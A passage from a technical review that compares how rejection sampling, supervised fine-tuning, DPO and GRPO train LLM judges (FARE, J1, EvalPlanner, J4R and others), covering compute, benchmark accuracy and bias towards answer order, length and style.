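The Meta and Yale study gives the clearest comparison of compute, because the same team ran both methods on the same kind of hardware. One epoch of supervised fine-tuning, a full pass through roughly 164,000 examples, took about 10 hours on 8 Nvidia A100 processors, or 80 GPU-hours. A hundred steps of GRPO took about 20 hours on 32 A100s, or 640 GPU-hours. The study's reasoning judges did best after two or three epochs of fine-tuning followed by 100 to 200 steps of GRPO, so reinforcement learning used roughly three to eight times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure excludes the compute used by the large teacher model to write the judgments.

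Xu and colleagues consider reinforcement learning too slow and demanding for FARE's 2.5 million samples. Three published runs allow a rough check of this view.

| Run | Evaluator size | Items in GRPO | GPU-hours | GPU-hours for 2.5 million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser | 7B | 819,000 | 960 | 2,900 |
| Meta and Yale, 100 steps | up to 8B | 205,000 | 640 | 7,800 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 27B | 237,000 | 2,000 | 21,000 |

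All three used A100s. The second row assumes that the reported batch size of 2,048 counts inputs. If it counts judgments, eight per input, the projection rises to about 62,000. The third row assumes one pass through the data. Even so, the projections come to between one day and three weeks on the 128 processors that DeepSeek used. Using millions of samples would therefore be a large expense for a university but an ordinary one for a big company.

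Reinforcement learning also adds less work over rejection sampling than over plain fine-tuning. FARE's evaluator generates four judgments for each of its 2.5 million items, and GRPO with groups of four would need the same 10 million. GRPO's extra work is training on all four judgments instead of one and switching more often between generation and training. FARE-20B switches about 10 times in a pass through its data, while GRPO with 512 items per step would switch about 4,900 times.

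Preparing the labels can take more compute than the reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues spent about 14 days on 8 A100s, or 2,700 GPU-hours, labelling chunks of reasoning for the 7B StepWiser, nearly three times as much as they spent on reinforcement learning.

The best support for Xu and colleagues comes from DeepSeek, and it concerns model size more than dataset size. Liu and colleagues also built evaluators from models with 236 and 671 billion parameters. Because they lacked resources, they trained these on 50,000 rejection-sampled judgments without reinforcement learning.

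## Which training method produces the more accurate evaluator?

FARE, trained by rejection sampling, has higher published scores than J1, trained by reinforcement learning. On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scores 55.7% and J1-8B 42.0%, while FARE-20B scores 64.3% and J1-70B 60.0%. These scores don't show which method is better, because the two teams started from different models and used different data. In most experiments that keep the starting model and data the same, reinforcement learning does better, but none of them uses a dataset as large as FARE's.

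### The published scores

Xu and colleagues published the scores below in October 2025. They tested some of the rival evaluators themselves and took other scores from earlier papers, including J1's from July 2025. The JudgeBench column shows consistent accuracy, and the other two show accuracy with the responses shown in a single order.

| Evaluator | Training | JudgeBench | PPE correctness | RM-Bench |
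|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | Rejection sampling | 55.7 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| J1-8B | GRPO | 42.0 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| CompassJudger-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-R1-14B | Distillation, then GRPO | 46.9 | 64.0 | 79.6 |
| FARE-20B | Rejection sampling | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 |
| RM-R1-32B | Distillation, then GRPO | 54.3 | 65.9 | 81.5 |
| J1-70B | GRPO | 60.0 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| EvalPlanner-70B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 56.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 |

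The 13.7-point gap between FARE-8B and J1-8B on JudgeBench amounts to 48 pairs, far more than chance would produce. The 4.3-point gap between FARE-20B and J1-70B is close to sampling noise. FARE-20B has a much clearer advantage in compute, because it uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, while J1-70B uses all 70 billion.

Some evaluators match or beat FARE on particular tests. CompassJudger-7B beats FARE-8B by three points on RM-Bench, and RM-R1-14B matches FARE-8B on PPE's correctness questions. FARE-20B leads J1-70B on those questions overall but trails it on the coding part, 59.3% to 66.0%.

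On ProcessBench, FARE-8B scores 63.5, slightly above the 61.9 of StepWiser-7B, which was trained with GRPO. StepWiser does better on the grade-school problems and FARE on the olympiad ones. Xiong and colleagues report that StepWiser reaches 64.1 with a majority vote over eight judgments, so the two are about equally accurate.

Both score lower than specialised process reward models, which are classifiers that score each step of a solution without writing a critique. ActPRM-7B scores 76.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM 73.5. ActPRM's training data is one of the two sources of step-level samples in FARE's dataset, so a lack of suitable data probably doesn't explain FARE-8B's lower score. FARE-20B scores 84.4, above the best process reward model in the comparison (78.3) and almost level with GPT-5 (84.6), though OpenAI's older o1-mini scores 87.9.

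When verifying answers against a reference, FARE-20B scores 85.1% on the hard part of VerifyBench. The model it was trained from, gpt-oss-20B, scores 83.6% without any evaluator training. This 1.5-point gain is a more relevant comparison than the 12.5-point lead over GPT-4o that Xu and colleagues stress.

### Gains over the starting model

Before Salesforce trained it, gpt-oss-20B scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, judging two fewer pairs correctly than the trained J1-70B. On RM-Bench it scored 89.9%, seven points higher than J1-70B. Most of the difference between the finished evaluators therefore existed before training. Gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model, while J1 started from Llama models that do not reason at length unless prompted.

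A fairer measure of a training method is how much it improves the starting model's accuracy. The table shows each evaluator's gain in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of the starting model's errors that the gain removes. For example, J1-70B's starting model scored 48.6% on JudgeBench, so it got 51.4% wrong. Training raised the score by 11.4 points, which removed 22% of those errors.

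| Evaluator | JudgeBench before and after | JudgeBench gain | PPE correctness gain | RM-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 48.3 → 55.7 | +7.4 (14%) | +3.3 (8%) | +1.1 (5%) |
| J1-8B | 32.3 → 42.0 | +9.7 (14%) | +4.5 (10%) | +19.4 (42%) |
| FARE-20B | 59.4 → 64.3 | +4.9 (12%) | +2.7 (10%) | +0.6 (6%) |
| J1-70B | 48.6 → 60.0 | +11.4 (22%) | +7.2 (21%) | +13.2 (43%) |

By this measure J1 does better, but weaker starting models have more room to gain because they make more errors, many of them easy to correct. Llama-3.1-8B often changes its verdict when the answers swap places, which greatly lowers its consistent accuracy. Averaged over the two orders, J1-8B's accuracy on JudgeBench is 57.3%, only 2.4 points above the 54.9% Llama scored before J1 training. Most of J1-8B's 9.7-point gain in consistent accuracy therefore comes from changing its verdict less often.

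Dividing the gain by the starting model's errors only partly corrects for this, because training removes the easy errors first. It is better to compare evaluators that started from about the same score. On JudgeBench, FARE-8B started at 48.3% and J1-70B at 48.6%, and J1-70B gained four points more. This is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because four points is only 14 pairs and J1-70B, as a much larger model, has more knowledge to draw on.

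FARE's gains also depend on which starting model they are measured against. FARE-8B's 7.4-point gain is over the warm-up model, and its gain on JudgeBench over the released Qwen3-8B is only 3.4 points. Xu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting to keep it fast, and a higher setting might have narrowed FARE-20B's lead.

### How the test set-up changes the scores

Whether an evaluator compares two answers or scores each one separately can matter as much as the training method. Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained a version of J1-8B that scores one response at a time, using the same data as the main version, which compares two. The single-response version gets 57.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0% for the main version and 55.7% for FARE-8B. FARE-8B therefore leads the main version by 13.7 points but trails the single-response version by 2 points.

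The advantage of scoring answers separately exists before training. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B gets 46.3% when it scores two answers separately and 32.3% when it compares them. This 14-point difference is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning in either format. The order of the answers can't affect an evaluator that sees one at a time, so it avoids the main penalty in consistent accuracy, but it fails a pair if it gives both answers the same score.

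Papers also report very different JudgeBench scores for the same untrained model, Qwen3-8B. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 64% when the model scores each answer separately. Xu and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode and had it compare answers, and they report 52.3%. The higher score would put the untrained model level with FARE-20B.

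Extra computation at test time has a smaller effect. A majority vote over 32 judgments raises accuracy on PPE's correctness questions from 59.2% to 61.9% for J1-8B and from 72.9% to 73.7% for J1-70B.

### General-purpose models have caught up

Trained evaluators were accurate for their size, but even when they came out they were not the most accurate judges. In the October 2025 comparison, GPT-5 scored 84.9% on JudgeBench, 20 points more than FARE-20B, and the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 70.3%.

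Newer open models are reducing that advantage. *JudgeProfile*, a September 2026 paper on subjectivity in judges, tests five general-purpose models: Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen 3.6-27B and Qwen 3.5-27B. Across the paper's set-ups, they score between 90.8% and 93.5% on RewardBench and between 66.4% and 70.8% on PPE's human votes. J1-70B scored 93.3% and 66.3% in July 2025. The papers probably didn't use exactly the same pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, general-purpose models less than half the size of J1-70B now do about as well on these two tests.

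RewardBench and the human votes in PPE are also poor tests for separating the best judges. Scores on RewardBench are close to the maximum, and people's preferences between chatbot answers vary too much for any judge to predict their votes reliably. Scores on JudgeBench are further from the maximum, but this comparison doesn't include the 2026 models' scores on it.

### J1 and EvalPlanner: the same data and starting models

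J1 and EvalPlanner provide a much better comparison of methods because they start from the same Llama models and train on the same 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner uses supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO, while J1 uses GRPO.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B | EvalPlanner-8B | J1-8B | Llama 70B | EvalPlanner-70B | J1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human votes | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
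| PPE correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Average | 49.5 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 72.3 | 74.1 |

At 8 billion parameters, J1 outscores EvalPlanner on all six benchmarks, by an average of 5.6 points. EvalPlanner-8B scores below Llama with no judge training on JudgeBench and on both parts of PPE, so the skills it learned through DPO apparently helped on RewardBench and RM-Bench but did not carry over to harder questions.

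At 70 billion parameters, J1's average lead shrinks to 1.8 points. It leads by only 12 pairs on JudgeBench and 8 on FollowBenchEval. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE correctness is more reliable because that test has over 12,000 pairs. But each score comes from a single training run, and J1 runs with almost identical recipes varied by two or three points.

The two recipes differ in more than the training algorithm. EvalPlanner writes a plan before it judges, but J1-8B performs equally well with a prompt that asks for a plan, so planning doesn't explain the gap. J1 also trains on each pair in both orders within the same batch. When Whitehouse and colleagues used one random order per pair instead, J1-8B's JudgeBench score fell from 42.0% to 36.6%, still six points above EvalPlanner-8B. GRPO therefore seems better than two rounds of DPO, at least at this size.

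This comparison has limited bearing on FARE, which doesn't use DPO or wrong judgments. EvalPlanner also drew new judgments from the updated model only once between its DPO rounds, while FARE-8B did so about 50 times.

The J1 paper also compares J1 with Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples from its R1 model. Those samples teach general reasoning, not judging. The 70B version still reaches 71.1% on PPE correctness and 80.8% on RM-Bench, within two points of J1-70B on both. On JudgeBench it scores 46.0%, below untrained Llama's 48.6% and far below J1's 60.0%. Much of J1's gain on PPE and RM-Bench may therefore come from learning to reason before answering, which distillation can also teach. On JudgeBench, which has a stricter scoring rule, training specifically on judging made a large difference.

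### One judge, four recipes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov report the largest published advantage for reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026). They trained models to judge creative writing. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This reference evaluator matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 more pairs as training data for smaller judges.

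They tried several recipes on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and measured how often it agreed with the reference evaluator:

| Training of the 4B judge | Agreement with the reference evaluator |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR (rejection sampling) | 60.7% |
| Distillation of Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

Rejection sampling had almost no effect, while GRPO scored 18.5 points higher than distillation. The test has 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of each score is at most about 1.6 points, and GRPO's lead is far too large to be sampling noise.

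Lucky guesses can explain why STaR failed. The judge's accuracy started only ten points above chance, so most judgments that passed the filter probably reached the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the reference evaluator's preferences. Fine-tuning on those judgments teaches the judge to keep giving the same kinds of reasons. GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but it penalises the same reasons when they lead to a wrong verdict, so reasons unrelated to the label are not reinforced on average.

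Distillation was at a disadvantage for a different reason. The reference evaluator writes no reasoning, so the training examples apparently came from an ordinary Qwen3-32B that had never learned the reference evaluator's preferences. A student model that imitates those examples has little chance of learning those preferences.

But supervised training did work when the judge learned only verdicts. Raychev and colleagues also fine-tuned judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning. All scored far above the untrained models, though below the GRPO judges of the same size. The poor results in the table therefore come from supervised training on reasoning. Mixing critiques with a large share of direct judgments, as FARE's training does, might have avoided much of this failure, but the experiment did not include such a mixture.

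The GRPO judge's high agreement with the reference evaluator also overstates how well it predicts readers' taste. If the judge's disagreements with the evaluator were unrelated to the evaluator's disagreements with readers' votes, the judge would match the votes on about 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21). Raychev and colleagues describe the test as evidence for their GRPO recipe rather than an exhaustive comparison of methods, so the alternatives may have received less tuning.

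### When reinforcement learning made a judge worse

In *Beyond Correctness* (August 2026), De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in medicine. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that J1-8B started from, using J1's prompts and reward and about 27,000 pairs, slightly more than J1 used.

The pairs were made by introducing errors into correct answers. In one pair, the task is to calculate a measure of kidney function from a patient's age, weight and a blood value in their record. The better answer uses the correct adjusted weight of 52.35 kg and the worse one uses 52.7 kg, which changes the result from 35.33 to 35.57 mL/min. Other pairs concern details extracted from clinical trial reports, and the rest come from exam questions with one correct option.

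The team compared four versions of the judge:

- the released Llama model
- supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 judgments written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6
- GRPO alone
- supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO

Each version judged about 3,000 held-out pairs three times, and its majority verdict on each pair counted. The two-stage version was the most accurate, averaging 0.81. The version trained with GRPO alone scored 0.06 below the untrained model. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for biomedical judges needs prior knowledge of the domain, which supervised fine-tuning supplies.

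That explanation is plausible, but others are possible. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, and set the GRPO learning rate to 10⁻⁶. A GRPO experiment with LoRA on a counting task, described below, used a rate 50 times higher. A rate this low could explain why GRPO failed to help, but not why it did harm. The winning version also had more training in total and learned from a far stronger model, so its success doesn't show that two stages beat one with equal resources.

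The labels in the extraction tasks are sometimes doubtful too. In one published example, the "better" list of trial details scores 0.26 out of 1 on overlap with the correct list, and the "worse" one scores 0.21. Both lists are poor and differ only in a few phrases, such as "Turbuhaler" instead of "Turbuhaler device". A judge trained on such pairs learns to predict the overlap score as much as to judge medical accuracy.

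A March 2026 study from Meta and Yale also found an advantage for distillation before reinforcement learning, but a smaller one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce scores from gpt-oss-120b and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Reinforcement learning alone (GRPO) did not make the judges worse, and it was nearly as good as using both stages. The 8B judge reached 86.0 with GRPO alone and 89.3 with both stages, while the 4B judge reached 85.1 and 85.9.

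In this study, the distilled reasoning came from the model that also set the labels, so it showed the judge why each response got its score. Reinforcement learning cannot use such explanations. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (September 2026) calls reinforcement learning on verdicts the dominant way to train judges, but criticises it for ignoring any written reasons that come with a label. The paper also points out that this method gives every word of a judgment the same credit, whether or not that word affected the verdict.

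Liu and colleagues' results for pairwise judges suggest that the training method can matter less than whether the judge reasons. Without reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 79.8% to 90.0%. With reasoning, distillation and GRPO raised it from 85.0% to 94.8%. The gains were almost the same, at 10.2 and 9.8 points, and the reasoning judge already led by about five points before training.

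### Why the experiments disagree

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the starting model sometimes shows, so it might fail when the model knows too little about a subject. This fits the medical results of De Oliveira and colleagues, whose two-stage judge gained 0.09 on calculation and extraction tasks but only 0.02 on exam questions. Judging exam answers requires medical facts that a model doesn't learn by practising judging.

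But a low starting score does not by itself predict failure. J1-8B's starting model scored only seven points above guessing on JudgeBench, and Raychev and colleagues' judge started ten points above guessing on stories, yet both gained a lot from GRPO. In the Meta and Yale study, the smaller judge also benefited less from distillation than the larger one, the opposite of what this explanation suggests. If prior skill matters, it is probably skill in the particular subject rather than overall accuracy as a judge.

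A judge that doesn't state a readable verdict gets no credit, so a method can raise accuracy just by teaching the output format. Liu and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's benefit after distillation to this. However, format explains little of the medical result. De Oliveira and colleagues report that 3.6% of responses were invalid for GRPO alone and 1.6% for the two-stage judge, and this two-point difference is too small to account for a loss of six points and a gain on top of it. They also tried Qwen models but left them out because many outputs were invalid, so their conclusions cover only one Llama model.

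The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning helps most where reasoning can establish the right answer. The J1 results give some support, since GRPO raised the 70B model's score by 7.2 points on PPE's correctness questions but by only 0.4 on its human votes. However, the largest gain in any of these experiments was on creative writing, the most subjective task.

The consistency of the labels explains both results better. PPE's votes came from thousands of visitors with different tastes, so no judge can predict them very accurately. A single model labelled all of Raychev and colleagues' stories, and another model can learn its preferences even if they are arbitrary. Reinforcement learning is therefore well suited to raising benchmark accuracy on subjective tasks with consistent labels, whether or not those labels reflect what readers want.

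Supervised methods might catch up with reinforcement learning when they have enough data, but experiments that train the same judge both ways show no clear trend as the amount of data increases.

| Judge | Items in GRPO | Score without GRPO | Score with GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B story judge | About 21,800 | 64.7 (distillation) | 83.2 | +18.5 |
| Llama 8B (EvalPlanner and J1) | 22,000 | 55.9 (DPO) | 61.5 | +5.6 |
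| Llama 70B (EvalPlanner and J1) | 22,000 | 72.3 (DPO) | 74.1 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 237,000 | 68.8 (rejection sampling) | 68.7 | −0.1 |
| StepWiser-1.5B | Up to 819,000 | 23.1 (rejection sampling) | 36.2 | +13.1 |

The tie at DeepSeek and the large gap for StepWiser both come from large datasets. Model size may explain the difference, since the gap is small for the two largest judges and wide for the two smallest. A larger model writes sound critiques more often before training, so rejection sampling has better ones to choose from. But the five comparisons differ in task, scale and supervised method, so they can only suggest this pattern. FARE-20B is also hard to classify, because it is large by total parameters but small by the number it uses per token.

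### The missing experiment

Nobody has trained the same starting model on a dataset like FARE's with both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026) reviewed the recipes behind open judges but did not test whether preference-based or reinforcement learning objectives work better than supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs.

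A small study on another task shows how to run such a test. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on counting problems with whole-number answers. Each problem filters and transforms a range of integers, then asks for something like the sum or median of the result. Rejection sampling and GRPO used the same prompts and the same checking program, and on two of the three prompt sets they drew the same number of samples, 19,200. Chaudhry fixed the main hypotheses before training and ran each version three times. He tried nine settings for rejection sampling on each prompt set but only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling can't explain a win for GRPO.

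| Training | Accuracy, easy prompts | Accuracy, mixed prompts | Accuracy, curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so one round of rejection sampling barely helped. The curated set contained only problems that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others. GRPO led by 10.9 points on this set, and drawing new samples from the updated model over three rounds recovered 3.2 of them. This fits the earlier evidence that resampling helps, but most of GRPO's lead comes from other causes, such as learning from wrong answers or updating the samples 300 times instead of three.

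GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0% and the GRPO models scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. The untrained model could already solve 98 of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, so GRPO mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chaudhry also tested a reward for stating an answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct. This raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3% but lowered accuracy on the model's most likely answers from 67.3% to 63.7%. A test of judges should include the same control to show how much of any gain comes from better formatting rather than better judgment.

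The result may not carry over to FARE. Chaudhry's version of rejection sampling keeps every correct answer, so easy problems dominate. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept in the mixed set (7%) come from hard problems. FARE's rule of keeping one correct answer per item would have raised that share to about 30%. Chaudhry also trained on at most 100 problems, while FARE uses each of its 2.5 million items once. A judge has only two possible verdicts on most items, so far more bad reasoning would pass the filter than on a counting problem.

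The decisive test for judges would train separate copies of gpt-oss-20B on FARE's data with rejection sampling and GRPO, using the same prompts and the same number of GPU-hours. Matching the number of samples isn't enough, because GRPO does more training on each item. The main argument for rejection sampling is that it could get through more items in the same GPU-hours. Each method would need its own tuning and at least three runs. ReasoningJudgeBench would be a better main benchmark than JudgeBench, which is much smaller.

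Running both methods on 22,000, 250,000 and 2.5 million items would also show whether the better method changes with the amount of data. A university laboratory could do the smallest of these runs. At the rates in the three published runs compared earlier, one pass of GRPO over J1's 22,000 pairs would take roughly 25 to 190 A100 GPU-hours.

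## Does training reduce bias towards answer order, length and style?

Both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning have made evaluators' verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. There is less evidence that training reduces bias towards length and style. One experiment suggests that rewarding an evaluator only for correct verdicts makes it rely more on surface features.

### Measuring the three biases

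The usual measure of position bias is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes when the two answers are swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that judges required to choose a winner had flip rates from 24% (gpt-oss-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1), compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

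Another measure is how far the share of "A" verdicts departs from one half. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, reports a difference of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, which picks one of the two positions about 69% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this property preference fairness, and calls giving the same verdict after the answers are swapped position consistency. A judge that chose at random would favor neither position but would still change its verdict on about half the pairs when the answers were swapped.

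Length bias is harder to measure because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reliability without Validity* correlates verdicts with the difference in length, which can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* measured style bias by comparing model judges with people. When only one answer in a pair had markdown formatting, people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. RM-Bench separates style from quality by including every good and bad answer in each style.

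Developers can also deal with order bias without training, by having the model judge each pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that change with the order. But this doubles the computation, and in *Judging the Judges* it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

### More consistency without a reward for it

Although FARE's training does not reward consistency, Xu and colleagues found that average consistency across five pairwise benchmarks rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the 8B model and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the 20B model. It rose steadily during training, as it also did in an earlier run that started from a different model. They conclude that more training data can by itself reduce common biases.

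Rejection sampling by itself reduces an evaluator's preference for one position. Suppose an evaluator can't tell which answer is better and picks A 70% of the time, while the labels are half A and half B. With four attempts per item, it matches the label at least once on 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99% of the items labelled A, but on only 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of those labelled B. If one correct judgment is kept for each of these items, 57% of the kept judgments are for A. If the evaluator learns to pick A at that rate, the next round lowers it to 52%.

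This makes the guesses fairer but not much more consistent. The flip rate on guessed pairs only falls from 58% towards 50%. FARE-8B's flip rate fell from 27% to 18%, a much larger proportional drop. Unless its initial preference for one position was very strong, most of the improvement must come from judging more pairs on their content.

It is less clear that the size of the dataset caused the improvement. The curves plot consistency against training progress, and a smaller dataset repeated for as many steps might have done as well. The average also includes When2Call, whose companion preference pairs were in FARE's training data.

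Vu and colleagues also provide evidence that large datasets reduce bias. On CoBBLEr, a benchmark of six judge biases, they found FLAMe much less biased than other models. It scored 0.08 for order bias, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for random guessing, and 0.03 for length bias, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4. FLAMe-Opt-RM, trained on a small reweighted mix, scored 0.15 for order bias, which is consistent with a benefit from more data, although the mix of tasks also changed. FLAMe has little bias on this test, but we can't tell how much training reduced it because there is no CoBBLEr score for PaLM-2 before judge training.

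Fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. *ConsistRM* (2026) scores judges on RewardBench and JudgeBench with the answers in both orders. A plain fine-tuning baseline ("vanilla RFT") improved the score by only 1.4 points, while the paper's own consistency training improved it by 5.3.

### Training pairs built to counter bias

Developers can also choose training pairs to target biases. *OffsetBias* (2024) adds pairs in which the worse answer has qualities that tend to mislead judges. Its test set, EvalBiasBench, covers six biases. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the whole set and on three of its parts.

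| Training | All | Length | Empty reference | Nested instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 23.5 | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary judge data | 66.3 | 76.5 | 34.6 | 29.2 |
| With OffsetBias pairs | 85.0 | 85.3 | 92.3 | 50.0 |

Most of the improvement on length came from ordinary judge data. The OffsetBias pairs added nine points, or three verdicts out of 34. They helped far more on "empty reference" items, which ordinary data had made the judge worse at. In these items, the user refers to a text that isn't attached, and a misled judge prefers an answer that invents its contents.

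*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that EvalBiasBench has only 80 hand-made items, and that the OffsetBias training pairs contain generic errors rather than errors that target particular biases. FARE's training mix includes OffsetBias, so its results aren't due purely to scale.

### J1's experiments with order

Whitehouse and colleagues tested several ways of reducing order bias in J1-8B. Their results on PPE's correctness questions are the most reliable, because that set has over 12,000 pairs.

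| Evaluator, 8B | Average accuracy over both orders | Consistent accuracy | Flipped verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO, same data) | 52.7 | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| J1, one random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, both orders and consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing J1 both answer orders did not change how often its verdict flipped here. It had seemed to help on JudgeBench, where flips fell from 32.9% to 27.7%, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs. The null result makes sense, because a reward for correct verdicts doesn't penalize order bias more than other errors. An evaluator that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it earns the same average reward as one that guesses at random.

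The consistency reward is 1 only if the evaluator is right in both orders, so the average reward for guessing equals the guesser's consistent accuracy: 0 for always picking the first answer, 0.25 for tossing a coin, and 0.50 for always picking the longer answer if length is unrelated to quality. The reward therefore discourages guessing by position, but it favors guessing by any fixed feature of the answers, including their length. J1's results fit this, as it became more consistent but no more accurate on average. With the consistency reward, flips fell by 8.1 points and consistent accuracy rose by 4.8, while average accuracy slipped from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of pairs that J1 failed to judge correctly in either order rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The paper doesn't break down the errors by answer length, so it is unknown whether J1 also came to rely more on length.

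### Judges that see one answer at a time

A pointwise judge, such as the single-response version of J1, scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. It can still produce a tie by giving both answers the same score.

Pointwise Llama-3.1-8B tied on 25.1% of PPE correctness pairs before J1's training and 9.4% after, while its ties on JudgeBench fell from 26.9% to 8.0%. The 70B version tied more often, on 13.7% and 16.6% of pairs respectively.

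Pointwise J1-8B has 53.8% consistent accuracy on PPE correctness, almost 15 points above the pairwise version trained on both orders. But if its ties were broken at random, its accuracy would be 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise version's average of 58.8%. The two formats therefore seem equally good at recognising the better answer, but the pointwise version's verdicts don't change with answer order.

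Ties can still lower a pointwise judge's results. On PPE's human votes, pointwise J1-70B scores 50.6% and the pairwise version scores 66.3%. Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer raises the pointwise result to 65.1%, which suggests that most of the gap came from ties.

### J4R: one group for both orders

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, each with its own group and its own average reward. When the bias is at its worst and the evaluator always picks the first answer, every judgment in one group is correct and every judgment in the other is wrong. Each reward then equals its group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the evaluator learns nothing from the pair.

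In the J4R paper, Xu and colleagues changed the grouping. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, treats both orders as versions of the same starting point. It samples 16 judgments in each order and gives each judgment the advantage

A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

For the evaluator that always picks the first answer, the second term is still zero, but half the judgments in the joint group are right, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each wrong judgment gets an advantage of −1 and each right one gets +1, which pushes the evaluator away from always picking the first answer.

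The comparison used the same set of about 10,000 pairs and the same starting model, CompassJudger-7B, for every method. Each cell in the table gives consistent accuracy, then consistency.

| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 / 68.9 | 37.7 / 68.6 |
| Distillation from Llama-3.1-70B | 42.9 / 62.9 | 33.0 / 57.1 |
| DPO with the same teacher | 46.6 / 68.3 | 38.8 / 69.7 |
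| GRPO, one order per pair, labels balanced | 52.0 / 73.4 | 41.3 / 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate prompts, twice the training time | 51.7 / 77.7 | 42.0 / 78.0 |
| J4R's joint and separate terms | 56.9 / 81.1 | 45.0 / 80.5 |
| J4R's joint term alone | 49.1 / 69.4 | 38.0 / 68.6 |

J4R has the highest consistency and accuracy on both tests. As with J1, most of the gain is in consistency. Its average accuracy in a single order, calculated from the two figures in each cell, rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

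The method also seems to need large groups of judgments. With 16 or 24 judgments per pair instead of 32, its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9% and 72.5% respectively, no better than ordinary GRPO achieved with 32.

### When a consistency bonus cancels out

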